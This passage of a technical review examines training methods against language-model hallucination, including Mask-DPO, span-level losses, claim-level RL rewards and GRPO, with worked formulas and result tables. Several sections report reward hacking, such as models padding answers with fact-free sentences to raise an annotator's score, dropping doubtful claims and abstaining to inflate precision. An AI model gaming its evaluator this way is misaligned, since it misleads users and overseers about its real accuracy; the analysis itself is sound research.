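| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The detector clearly used the source when judging summaries but hardly needed it for questions. Chundru and Biswas suggest that implausible names or numbers reveal the false answers. The detector could equally be recognising how ChatGPT phrases an answer when asked for a convincing falsehood. The very high starting rate fits this second explanation, since a chat model's fluent sentences may resemble ChatGPT's false answers more than a dataset's reference answers. If so, part of the fall from 85.5% to 37.7% is a change of style, but nobody checked the generated answers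 by hand, so how much is unknown.

They then tested the detector on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims paired with research abstracts that support or contradict them. On 106 test claims its AUROC was 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance and far below its 0.977 on HaluEval. Its accuracy was 34.9% and its F1 score 0.517. Calling every claim false would produce the same scores if 37 of the 106 were false.

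| Detector | AUROC on SciFact |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval | 0.515 |
| DeBERTa trained on SciFact | 0.582 |
| DeBERTa trained on HaluEval, then SciFact | 0.610 |
| PubMedBERT trained on SciFact | 0.808 |

PubMedBERT is a model pretrained on biomedical papers, and Chundru and Biswas fine-tuned it on only 484 SciFact examples. With so few test claims, the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.05, so its lead is real but its exact score is uncertain. The other three scores are too close to rank. If these detectors labelled pairs of one supported and one contradicted claim, the HaluEval detector would get about 48 in 100 the wrong way round, and PubMedBERT about 19. SciFact's claims are single statements with the evidence supplied, so labelling long medical answers would probably be harder.

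### On-policy pairs against corrected and corrupted ones

On-policy pairs target errors that the model actually makes, in its own wording. Lin and colleagues' pilot study supports using them, and Ye and colleagues got their largest gains for BART from its own summaries when these differed little from each other. The main contrary evidence comes from EVER. None of these text studies compares sampled errors with planted ones while keeping everything else the same.

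On-policy pairs require the model to get a fact right some of the time. If each sampled answer gives the correct date with probability $p$, the chance that exactly one of two answers is correct is $2p(1-p)$. This chance is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, under 10% when $p$ is 0.05, and zero when the model never gives the correct date. Researchers can sample more answers, but many facts in a field that pretraining covered thinly will still produce few or no useful pairs.

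Planted errors avoid this problem but create another, because DPO can widen the margin between the two answers through any difference in their text. Suppose the chosen answer to a question about Marie Curie's birthplace is "Warsaw", and the rejected one is "Marie Curie was born in the Polish city of Kraków". The model can greatly lower the loss by making the opening "Marie Curie was born in" less likely, without changing which city it would name after those words. It then learns to answer briefly, and may make as many errors as before if its own errors occur in one-word answers. Making the planted error a minimal edit of the true answer removes most of this shortcut, though the model may never have been likely to make that error.

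More direct evidence comes from models that describe images. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, sort earlier methods into those that plant errors, those that have an expert correct the model's answers, and those that compare two of the model's own answers. They report that the last kind did much better on hallucination benchmarks. The methods also differed in data and training settings, so this is not a controlled comparison.

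They also argue that DPO may fail to learn from an expert's text because the weight on each pair's update shrinks as the margin grows. Suppose the reference model gives the expert's answer a log-probability of −200, while the model's own answers of that length are around −60. If training raises the expert's answer to −150 and leaves the rejected answer alone, the margin is 50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.007, so training on this pair almost stops. But the expert's answer is still about $10^{39}$ times less probable than the model's own, so the model will practically never write it.

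This argument is about reproducing the expert's exact text. A model may still learn from text it would never write, because training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. The gains from EVER's retrieval-based pairs suggest that this happens. But the argument does imply that a growing margin in favour of corrected or borrowed answers is poor evidence that the model has learned to give them.

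Yang and colleagues address this problem by first running SFT on the corrected answers and then using the resulting model as DPO's reference model, so that the corrected answers are close to what the model would write. With 4,800 training examples, they report a hallucination rate on AMBER, an image-description benchmark, 13.26% below that of the best earlier method, which had used 16,000. The facts in their corrections are visible in the image, so the model can learn to describe images more accurately. A model writing a biography from memory has no such evidence in its prompt, and the same SFT step could train it to assert facts it never learned, a practice Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. The method therefore looks more promising for summaries and retrieval-augmented answers, where the prompt includes the supporting text.

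## Training on sentences and spans instead of whole answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, even when a claim checker ranks it the best of several. DPO treats each answer as one unit, so it rewards false sentences in the chosen answer and penalises true sentences in the rejected one. F-DPO, which gives each answer a single factuality label, has the same problem.

The benefit of training on spans instead of whole answers depends on how much of a flawed answer is wrong. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful spans in summaries by four small open models. In summaries with at least one such span, the marked tokens made up between 8% and 43% of the text on average, depending on the model and the dataset. Penalising a whole summary would therefore also penalise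 a lot of text that GPT-4o did not mark as unfaithful.

### The Mask-DPO loss

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, keep DPO's pairs but drop the sentences that push in the wrong direction. An annotator model gives each sentence $s_i$ a label $a_i$, which is 0 if it finds no hallucination and 1 if it finds one. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the sentence's log-probability since the start of training, given the prompt and the sentences before it:

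$$\delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

The masked loss adds up only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and only the hallucinated sentences of the rejected one:

$$M_w = \sum_{i \in y_w,\; a_i = 0} \delta_i, \qquad M_l = \sum_{j \in y_l,\; a_j = 1} \delta_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M_w - M_l)\big)\big]$$

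Suppose that each answer has three sentences, and that training has changed their log-probabilities as follows.

| Sentence | Change $\delta$ | Part of the ordinary margin | Part of the masked margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, true | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chosen, true | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chosen, false | +0.8 | 0.8 | left out |
| Rejected, false | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rejected, true | −0.9 | 0.9 | left out |
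| Rejected, false | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Ordinary DPO treats the whole margin of 4.2 as progress, but 0.8 of it came from making a false sentence more likely and 0.9 from making a true one less likely. Masking those two sentences removes 1.7 and leaves a margin of 2.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight on the pair's next update is 0.438 with the mask and 0.397 without it, so the masked version gives this pair slightly more weight and trains only on the four sentences whose probabilities should change.

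The mask only removes the false sentence in the chosen answer from the loss; it does not train the model to make that sentence less likely. The sentence stays in the text, so the model still learns to write the next sentence as a continuation of it.

### What Mask-DPO changed

Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and ANAH-v2, an annotator model built from the ANAH labels, marked every sentence. The answers with the largest and smallest shares of hallucination-free sentences formed the preference pair for that question. The main test used 177 further ANAH questions on topics that were not in the training set. The team also had the model write the 183 FActScore biographies, a task for which it had no training examples.

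For comparison, they trained the same model separately with their own version of FactTune, which ranks answers by FActScore, and with ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by ANAH-v2. The table gives the factuality scores, averaged over five runs for the trained models.

| Model | ANAH questions, ANAH-v2 score | ANAH questions, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | Biographies, correct / false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
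| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.8 / 31.6 |
| with FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.9 / 24.0 |
| with ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported | not reported |
| with Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.2 / 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.4% | 21.9% | 40.5% | 23.6 / 31.6 |

The headline gain is 28.3 points on the ANAH questions, against 9.1 on biographies, but the two gains were measured by different scorers. ANAH-v2 chose the training pairs, set the masks and then scored the ANAH test, whereas FActScore scored the biographies. When FActScore scores the ANAH questions as well, the gain there is only 6.1 points. By the same measure, then, the model improved at least as much on biographies as on the kind of question it had trained on. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement transfers, and a reason to distrust the 28.3-point gain.

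Gu and colleagues acknowledge that using one annotator for both jobs risks reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without getting better at the task. They argue that the FActScore results show this was not serious. The direction of the change seems real, but its size could be exaggerated because they count sentences labelled "no fact" as free of hallucination. For example, an answer with two true sentences and two false ones scores 50%. Adding an introductory line and a friendly closing remark, neither of which states a fact, raises the score to 67%.

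The published example suggests that the model learned this. Asked what a hei-tiki is (a Māori neck pendant), the tuned model introduces "some key facts", mentions Māori cultural heritage three times and ends with "I hope this helps you understand what a hei-tiki is!" Its answer also states that the pendant's exact purpose is not well documented, although the reference document describes it as a fertility symbol. Across the test set, the number of sentences that ANAH-v2 accepted rose by 19%, while the number of correct facts per answer, as measured by FActScore, barely changed (5.95 before tuning, 5.90 after).

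On biographies, the main change was that the model produced fewer facts, with false ones falling by 52% and correct ones by 28%. Its score came close to the 70B model's, but the 70B model produced nearly twice as many correct facts per biography. FactTune scored 1.4 points lower than Mask-DPO but kept almost all of the correct facts, so a reader who wants information might prefer FactTune.

### How much of the gain comes from the mask

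Ordinary DPO on the same pairs produces about two-thirds of the improvement on the ANAH questions with either scorer. The mask adds the remaining third, or 9.1 points by ANAH-v2 and 2.1 by FActScore. Gu and colleagues did not test ordinary DPO on biographies, so their study doesn't show whether the benefit of masking itself transfers to that task.

How the answers were ranked mattered at least as much. FactTune and the ordinary DPO run use the same loss and differ mainly in which scorer ranked the pairs, yet their ANAH-v2 scores differ by 11.6 points. Their FActScore results differ by only 0.8 points, so much of the ANAH-v2 gap may reflect agreement between the training annotator and the test annotator.

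Training on finer units helped little without factuality labels. Gu and colleagues tried TDPO, which applies DPO's drift penalty token by token, and SePO, which trains only on tokens that another model picks out as important. TDPO reached 71.0% and SePO 58.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO. Neither method uses labels showing which tokens are false. *TokenRatio* (2026), a newer method, likewise derives token-level preferences from comparisons of whole answers, so it too has to infer from many pairs which tokens are false, although a fact-checker could mark them directly.

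Masking also didn't stop pairs from a bad source from lowering the score. When the same model wrote the chosen answers with the reference document in its prompt, the score after training was 39.4%, ten points lower than before training. The test answers more than doubled in number of sentences, and most of the sentences were false. FLAME's pilot study had the same outcome, while EVER gained from similar pairs. EVER started from a chat model, but so did Mask-DPO, so that can't be the whole reason for the difference.

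### More topics or more questions

Gu and colleagues then asked whether, for a fixed number of training questions, it is better to add new topics or more questions about the same ones. A topic here is usually the person, object or event that a question is about.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0% (894 topics) | 69.0% (one question) |
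| 5,364 | 71.6% (1,788 topics) | 73.0% (two questions) |
| 8,046 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

With 2,682 questions, covering every topic once scored 4 points higher than covering a third of the topics three times. With 5,364 questions, the advantage of broader coverage was 1.5 points. These comparisons at equal question counts are modest evidence for breadth, and they rest on ANAH-v2 alone. The team also points out that the score climbs faster when topics are added, but this adds no further evidence, because both series end at the same run and the one that adds topics starts lower.

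Their explanation is that a model stores topics in something like a network and hallucinates when it confuses a topic with its neighbours. Training on one topic would then help the model tell nearby topics apart. To test this, they split the training topics into a half near the test topics and a half far from them, measuring distance with the model's own internal vectors. Llama scored 73.4% after training on the near half and 68.9% after training on the far half. Scores after training on two random halves differed by only 0.6 points. When they measured distance with another model's vectors, the near half's score was less than a point higher than the far half's.

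That is decent evidence that training transfers less to questions that are farther from the training data in the trained model's own representations. A preference set about celebrities and landmarks might therefore do little for questions about enzymes.

Gu and colleagues go further, claiming that training changed the model's knowledge rather than only making correct answers more likely. They sampled up to 256 answers per question from the model before and after training, and kept the best from each. They argue that if training had only made correct answers more likely, the two models' best answers should converge.

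| Answers drawn | Before training | After Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% |

The gap narrowed from 22.9 points to 13.1, though the tuned model also had less room to improve. The untrained model's best answer out of 16 already beat the tuned model's typical answer, as one would expect if training mainly made existing good answers more common. ANAH-v2 both picked and scored the best answers, so emptier sentences could account for some of the remaining gap.

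### Rewards for parts of an answer

DPO is not the only way to use labels on parts of a text. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF gives one reward at the end of the answer. Wu and colleagues gave rewards along the way, and matched the unit to the type of error:

- part of a sentence, for irrelevant or repetitive text
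- a sentence, for facts that the supplied passages contradict or do not support
- the whole answer, for missing information

The researchers chose these units because annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. They trained three reward models on the annotations, then used them to train T5-large, a small older model, to answer questions from passages. The factuality reward model accepted 81.6% of the resulting sentences, compared with 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 74.9% before either kind of training. Annotators also found fewer factual errors. Overall, they preferred the fine-grained model's answer in 30.5% of 200 comparisons and the ordinary one's in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

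The two methods learned from different annotations, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the unit's size. A side experiment on toxic language isolates it by using the same toxicity detector to score either the finished text or each sentence as the model generated it. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward for the whole text, and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence.

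*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of how the size of the rewarded unit affects factuality. In its method, RLFH, the model being trained splits its own answer into atomic claims and compares each with retrieved Wikipedia text. It grades each claim on a scale from "correct" to "wrong" and rates how informative it is. RLFH then finds the words that express the claim and places the reward on the last of them. True claims earn a positive reward and false or unverifiable ones a negative reward, with larger amounts for more important claims. A second reward for informative sentences discourages the model from simply saying less.

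Wen and colleagues tested this with the reward given for each claim, for each sentence, or as a single sum at the end. They trained only on HotpotQA questions, so the biographies below test transfer. A separate, larger model did the final scoring.

| Model and unit of reward | Average score, three test sets | Biographies: score | Correct / false facts | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.8% | 46.7% | 20.9 / 23.1 | 73% |
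| whole answer | 65.1% | 49.3% | 20.2 / 20.0 | 65% |
| sentence | 65.5% | 50.6% | 19.7 / 18.4 | 64% |
| claim | 66.8% | 52.3% | 17.5 / 15.5 | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 63.9% | 48.7% | 17.7 / 12.5 | 84% |
| whole answer | 64.7% | 51.6% | 15.9 / 9.3 | 88% |
| sentence | 66.9% | 52.0% | 17.1 / 10.8 | 92% |
| claim | 68.6% | 55.8% | 17.3 / 11.0 | 79% |

Training on smaller units raised both models' average scores slightly. With Qwen, each step to a smaller unit also brought fewer correct facts and more refusals. Llama's results are more encouraging, since the claim-level version kept nearly all of its correct facts. That version still had more false facts per biography than the whole-answer version, so its advantage is a better balance of correct and false facts.

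### Losses on single spans

A third approach needs neither pairs nor reinforcement learning. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had people mark spans in 16,000 image descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis" (interpretation such as praise of a scene's vibrancy). Their loss, which they call fine-grained DPO, treats each span as its own training example. With $r$ as the change in the span's log-probability relative to the reference model,

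$$\ell = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\beta r) & \text{if the span is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma(-\beta r) & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

This handles the earlier example differently from Mask-DPO. With $\beta = 0.5$, the study's setting, the false sentence that had gained 0.8 now has a loss of 0.913, up from 0.693 at the start, so training pushes the sentence's probability back down. The true sentence that had lost 0.9 has a loss of 0.943, so training pushes its probability back up.

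On 50 new images, annotators judged 83% of the tuned model's descriptive words accurate, up from 71%. The descriptions also became somewhat more generic. When Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as an error in training too, accuracy was 70%, no better than before training. They suspect this is because the analysis often comes last, so a model that avoids it may carry on describing the image and run out of true things to mention.

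For text, Huang and colleagues compared ways of penalising only the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as unfaithful. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training loss, while unlikelihood training minimises $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the marked token's probability. Both push the token's score down, gradient ascent in proportion to $1-p$ and unlikelihood training in proportion to $p$. At $p = 0.01$, gradient ascent therefore still pushes at 0.99, while unlikelihood training pushes at only 0.01. Unlikelihood training almost stops once the error is rare, which probably explains why the team found it more stable than gradient ascent and the most effective method overall. GPT-4o also supplied one of the three test scores, but the other two came from separate models.

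*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) combines sentence labels with a label for the whole answer. It uses KTO, a method related to DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each text, because sentences from two different answers can seldom be paired. A sentence counts as good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. In an independent test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that the released model beat its base by 2.7 points, but their own training run lost 2.6 points where the original paper reports a gain of 24.8. They had left out the general preference data that the original run mixed in, and the original paper also found no gain without it, so the sentence-level loss was apparently not enough alone. Amatya and colleagues also compared five factuality methods, not including Mask-DPO, on a common benchmark and found almost no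 significant improvement over the untrained model.

Work from 2026 extends the idea to longer texts and to reasoning. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) rewards long documents segment by segment. A controlled baseline in that study indicates that crediting the right segment helps, beyond any benefit from frequent rewards making training less noisy. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) looks at individual reasoning steps, where a model may know the facts and still combine them wrongly.

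| Method | Unit of credit | Source of the labels | What counters omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues (Mask-DPO) | Sentence | ANAH-v2 | Nothing |
| Wu and colleagues | Part-sentence, sentence and whole answer | Reward models trained on human labels | A completeness reward |
| Wen and colleagues (RLFH) | Atomic claim | The model itself, with reference text | A reward for informative sentences |
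| Gunjal and colleagues | Span | People | Nothing |
| Huang and colleagues | Span | GPT-4o | Imitation of faithful summaries |
| Huang and Chen (FactAlign) | Sentence and whole answer | GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia | A target number of claims |

### Wrong labels, linked sentences and missing facts

Random labelling errors do limited damage. Suppose a chosen answer has eight true sentences and two false ones, and the annotator labels nine sentences in ten correctly. On average the mask keeps 7.2 true sentences and 0.2 false ones, so under 3% of the sentences the model learns from are false, compared with 20% under ordinary DPO. In practice the figure will be higher, because picking the best-scoring of 32 answers favours those whose errors the annotator missed.

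Consistent errors are worse because training repeats them thousands of times. Wu and colleagues' factuality reward model judged 78% of sentences correctly. Its mistakes often involved sentences that rephrased a passage instead of copying it, which may train the language model to copy. In RLFH, the choice of judge changed what the model wrote. Llama's biographies contained 17.3 correct facts when it judged itself and 5.7 when DeepSeek-V2-Lite judged it, although the factuality scores were only four points apart. *CAPO* (2025), which penalises single wrong steps in mathematical reasoning, cites errors like these as its reason for not using a trained reward model.

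Training on sentences has the same problem as training on whole answers, because one sentence often mixes true and false claims. If a sentence in a rejected answer gives Marie Curie's birthplace correctly but her birth year wrongly, Mask-DPO lowers the probability of both. Gu and colleagues expect labels on clauses or phrases to work better, but had no annotator that could supply them.

Spans have a different weakness, because an error can begin before the words an annotator marks. For example, a model might invent the claim that Curie "later published a novel, *The Radium Lamp*". Once the model has written "published a novel", no title can make the sentence true. If training penalises only the title, the model may invent another one. Reinforcement learning can in principle assign some of the penalty to earlier words, since it estimates how much reward each partial answer is likely to lead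 to.

Labels on the sentences or spans of an answer can't mark what the answer leaves out. Nothing in Mask-DPO's loss discourages a model from dropping a true but risky sentence, and the biographies written by models trained with it did lose correct facts. FactAlign sets a target of 100 claims per answer, which rewards quantity whether or not the claims matter. Wu and colleagues came closest to measuring omission directly. Their annotators marked the passage sentences whose information an answer should have included, and a reward model learned to prefer the more complete of two answers. Without that reward, the answers stayed concise and factual, but their completeness score fell from 0.266 to 0.123. The method needs passages that contain the full answer, which a model writing from memory doesn't have.

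## Rewarding checked claims during training

Researchers usually collect the pairs for DPO once, before training starts. The pairs go out of date as the model changes, because it may stop making the errors in the rejected answers and start making others that no pair contains. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training. A claim checker scores each answer, and this score is the reward that determines how the next update changes the model. Wen and colleagues' RLFH works this way and rewards individual claims. Most later studies give one reward to the whole answer and use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

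### One step of GRPO

GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Some other algorithms train a second network to estimate the expected reward. *KARL* (2026), a method for training models to respect the limits of their knowledge, uses GRPO partly because GRPO doesn't need this second network.

Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of Marie Curie, and the model writes four answers with 20 claims each. The reward for each answer is its factual precision.

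| Answer | True claims | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.41 |

The advantage $A_i$ is the difference from the average divided by the group's standard deviation, here 0.141. The update then adjusts the model to increase

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

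$N$ is the number of answers, $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function limits how far one batch of answers can move the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 in answer 1 does not increase the objective further, and neither does lowering it below 0.24 in answer 4. The last term penalises drift from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions.

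GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training makes the ten true claims in answer 4 less likely along with the ten false ones. Ordinary DPO has the same weakness.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them because every advantage is zero. Larger groups make this less likely. If the model gets a fact right 5% of the time, about 34% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong versions, compared with 10% of pairs. Like on-policy pairs, larger groups don't help with facts the model never produces.

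### Learning to Reason for Factuality

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with GRPO on long answers. They did so partly because models trained to reason at length before answering made more factual errors than similar models without that training. DeepSeek-R1's factual precision averaged 44.7% on six sets of questions, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers suspect this is because reinforcement learning for reasoning models mainly rewards mathematics and code.

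In one study, researchers set out to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason about facts. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 training questions in the style of real user requests and existing factual prompts. The researchers used 3,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question. They used the other 4,000 for both DPO and GRPO.

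For DPO, the team again sampled ten answers to each question and picked the two with the largest difference in precision. They kept only pairs with a gap of more than 10 percentage points and nearly equal lengths, which left 3,700 pairs. More accurate answers tend to be shorter, so without the length requirement DPO would have trained the model to write less.

GRPO had no fixed pairs. The model wrote four answers to each question, and the reward for each was

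$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+S) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $S$ is the number of those claims that evidence supports. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, which a language model scores by comparing the answer with one from the untrained model. An answer in the wrong format receives a reward of −1.

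The claim counts came from VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and compares them with web search results. The original version took about two minutes per answer, too slow for training, which computes the reward thousands of times. The team cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but the checker alone used 32 high-end graphics processors.

The six test sets were LongFact, 141 FavaBench prompts, the 241 factual AlpacaEval instructions, the 183 FActScore biographies, and the hardest parts of two newer benchmarks, FactBench and Factory. The original VeriScore counted the claims, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than the untrained model's. The table gives averages over the six sets.

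| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| The same, with detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
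| GRPO for all three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO for all three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The team's main model is rewarded for precision and relevance, but not for detail. It reduced unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer while increasing the number of supported ones. Its precision is almost the same as DPO's, so its advantage over DPO is its win rate, which is 16.6 points higher.

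Online training explains at most part of that advantage. The researchers chose the DPO pairs for precision alone, but the main model's reward also included relevance. With precision as the only reward, GRPO's win rate was 5.7 points above DPO's, and adding the relevance term raised it by the other 10.9. FLAME discards factuality pairs whose answers differ too much in helpfulness, and a similar filter might have narrowed the gap.

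The results on the hard Factory prompts suggest that some of the gain came from a change in which claims the model made. Its precision on these prompts rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 22.3% precision on the same prompts. An 8B model is unlikely to have learned so much about obscure subjects from 7,000 questions without reference answers. It probably shifted towards claims that are easy to get right. GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 47.1% of the time.

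The team used VeriScore for both the reward and the test score, although in different implementations, and nobody checked the answers by hand. The team acknowledges that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

### How a score can rise without more knowledge

Suppose a model writes an answer with 20 claims, 15 of them true, for a precision of 0.75. If it then writes only its eight highest-confidence claims, and seven are true, precision rises to 0.875, even though the model has learned nothing new and the answer contains eight fewer true claims.

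F1@K combines precision with a rough measure of completeness. $K$ is the number of true claims a good answer should contain, often set to the median number of claims per answer across the prompt set.

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The next table applies this with $K = 15$ to the same model answering in different ways.

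| Answer | True / total claims | Precision | F1@15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 / 20 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Shortened | 7 / 8 | 0.875 | 0.61 |
| Original plus ten safe truths | 25 / 30 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| "I don't know" | 0 / 0 | undefined | 0 |

F1@K penalises the short answer but rewards the padded one, even if the ten extra claims are barely relevant to the question. The ranking also depends on $K$. With $K = 8$, the shortened answer would score 0.875 and beat the original. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider $K$ too arbitrary and report the number of supported claims instead.

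### Brevity

An all-or-nothing reward strongly encourages a model to write less. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward with GRPO on two Qwen3 reasoning models in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A larger model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This takes less computation than checking each claim separately, and the researchers expected it to be harder to exploit, because a change of style earns no partial credit.

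If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has no errors 21% of the time, and one with 14 claims has none 49% of the time. Dropping doubtful claims is the quickest way to raise the reward, and the model did this. Its biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims it dropped were wrong.

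The next table compares the binary reward with other training methods. The long answers are biographies and WildHalu descriptions, and the short ones are responses to questions from PopQA and GPQA.

| Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO with VeriScore as reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
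| GRPO with the binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Both kinds of online training reduced false claims far more than DPO did. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found no such gap in precision. The two teams built their DPO pairs in much the same way but started from different models. Because their results conflict, it is uncertain how much online training adds.

The penalty for drift kept the answers from shrinking further. When Chen, Asai and colleagues tested different values of $\beta$, which sets the weight of this penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers at 0.001, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with the 8B model used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe setting probably depends on the model.

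The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which makes it less surprising that the binary reward did not hurt performance on those benchmarks. The limit apparently did not hold for the VeriScore baseline, whose AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so the comparison of side effects may be uneven.

Checking only for contradictions lets an invented detail pass if no retrieved page mentions the subject. The model does not seem to have exploited this much, because the final test counted unsupported claims as false and still showed a large improvement. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prevents this by giving its claim reward only when the reference material supports every claim.

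### Abstention

A model can also avoid false claims by declining to answer, which raises its score on measures that leave out refusals, such as FActScore. Amatya and colleagues found this effect in KnowRL, a method that gives a model +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The released model declined most of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and its reported score, which leaves out refusals, rose from 2.0 to 5.7. In some of the team's own training runs, the model ended up refusing almost everything.

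The binary reward carries a similar risk, because "I don't know" contains no errors and so receives the full reward. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, 20.6% of its answers were right, compared with 20.2% before training. Training therefore left its knowledge much the same but made it better at identifying which answers were likely to be wrong. This is some of the clearest support for the hypothesis that such training changes when a model answers but seldom changes its knowledge.

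*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward of +1 for a correct short answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose GRPO samples two answers to a question, one wrong and one "I don't know". If the reward were −1 for anything but a correct answer, both would get −1, so both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing. With the three-level reward, the average is −0.5, so the abstention has a positive advantage and the wrong answer a negative one. A correct answer in the group raises the average, which can give the abstention a negative advantage, and the model then learns to answer that question.

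As in Kalai and colleagues' scoring example, the reward for abstaining determines how confident the model should be before it answers. Here, answering earns $2p - 1$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of being right. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three different rewards for abstaining on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
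|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

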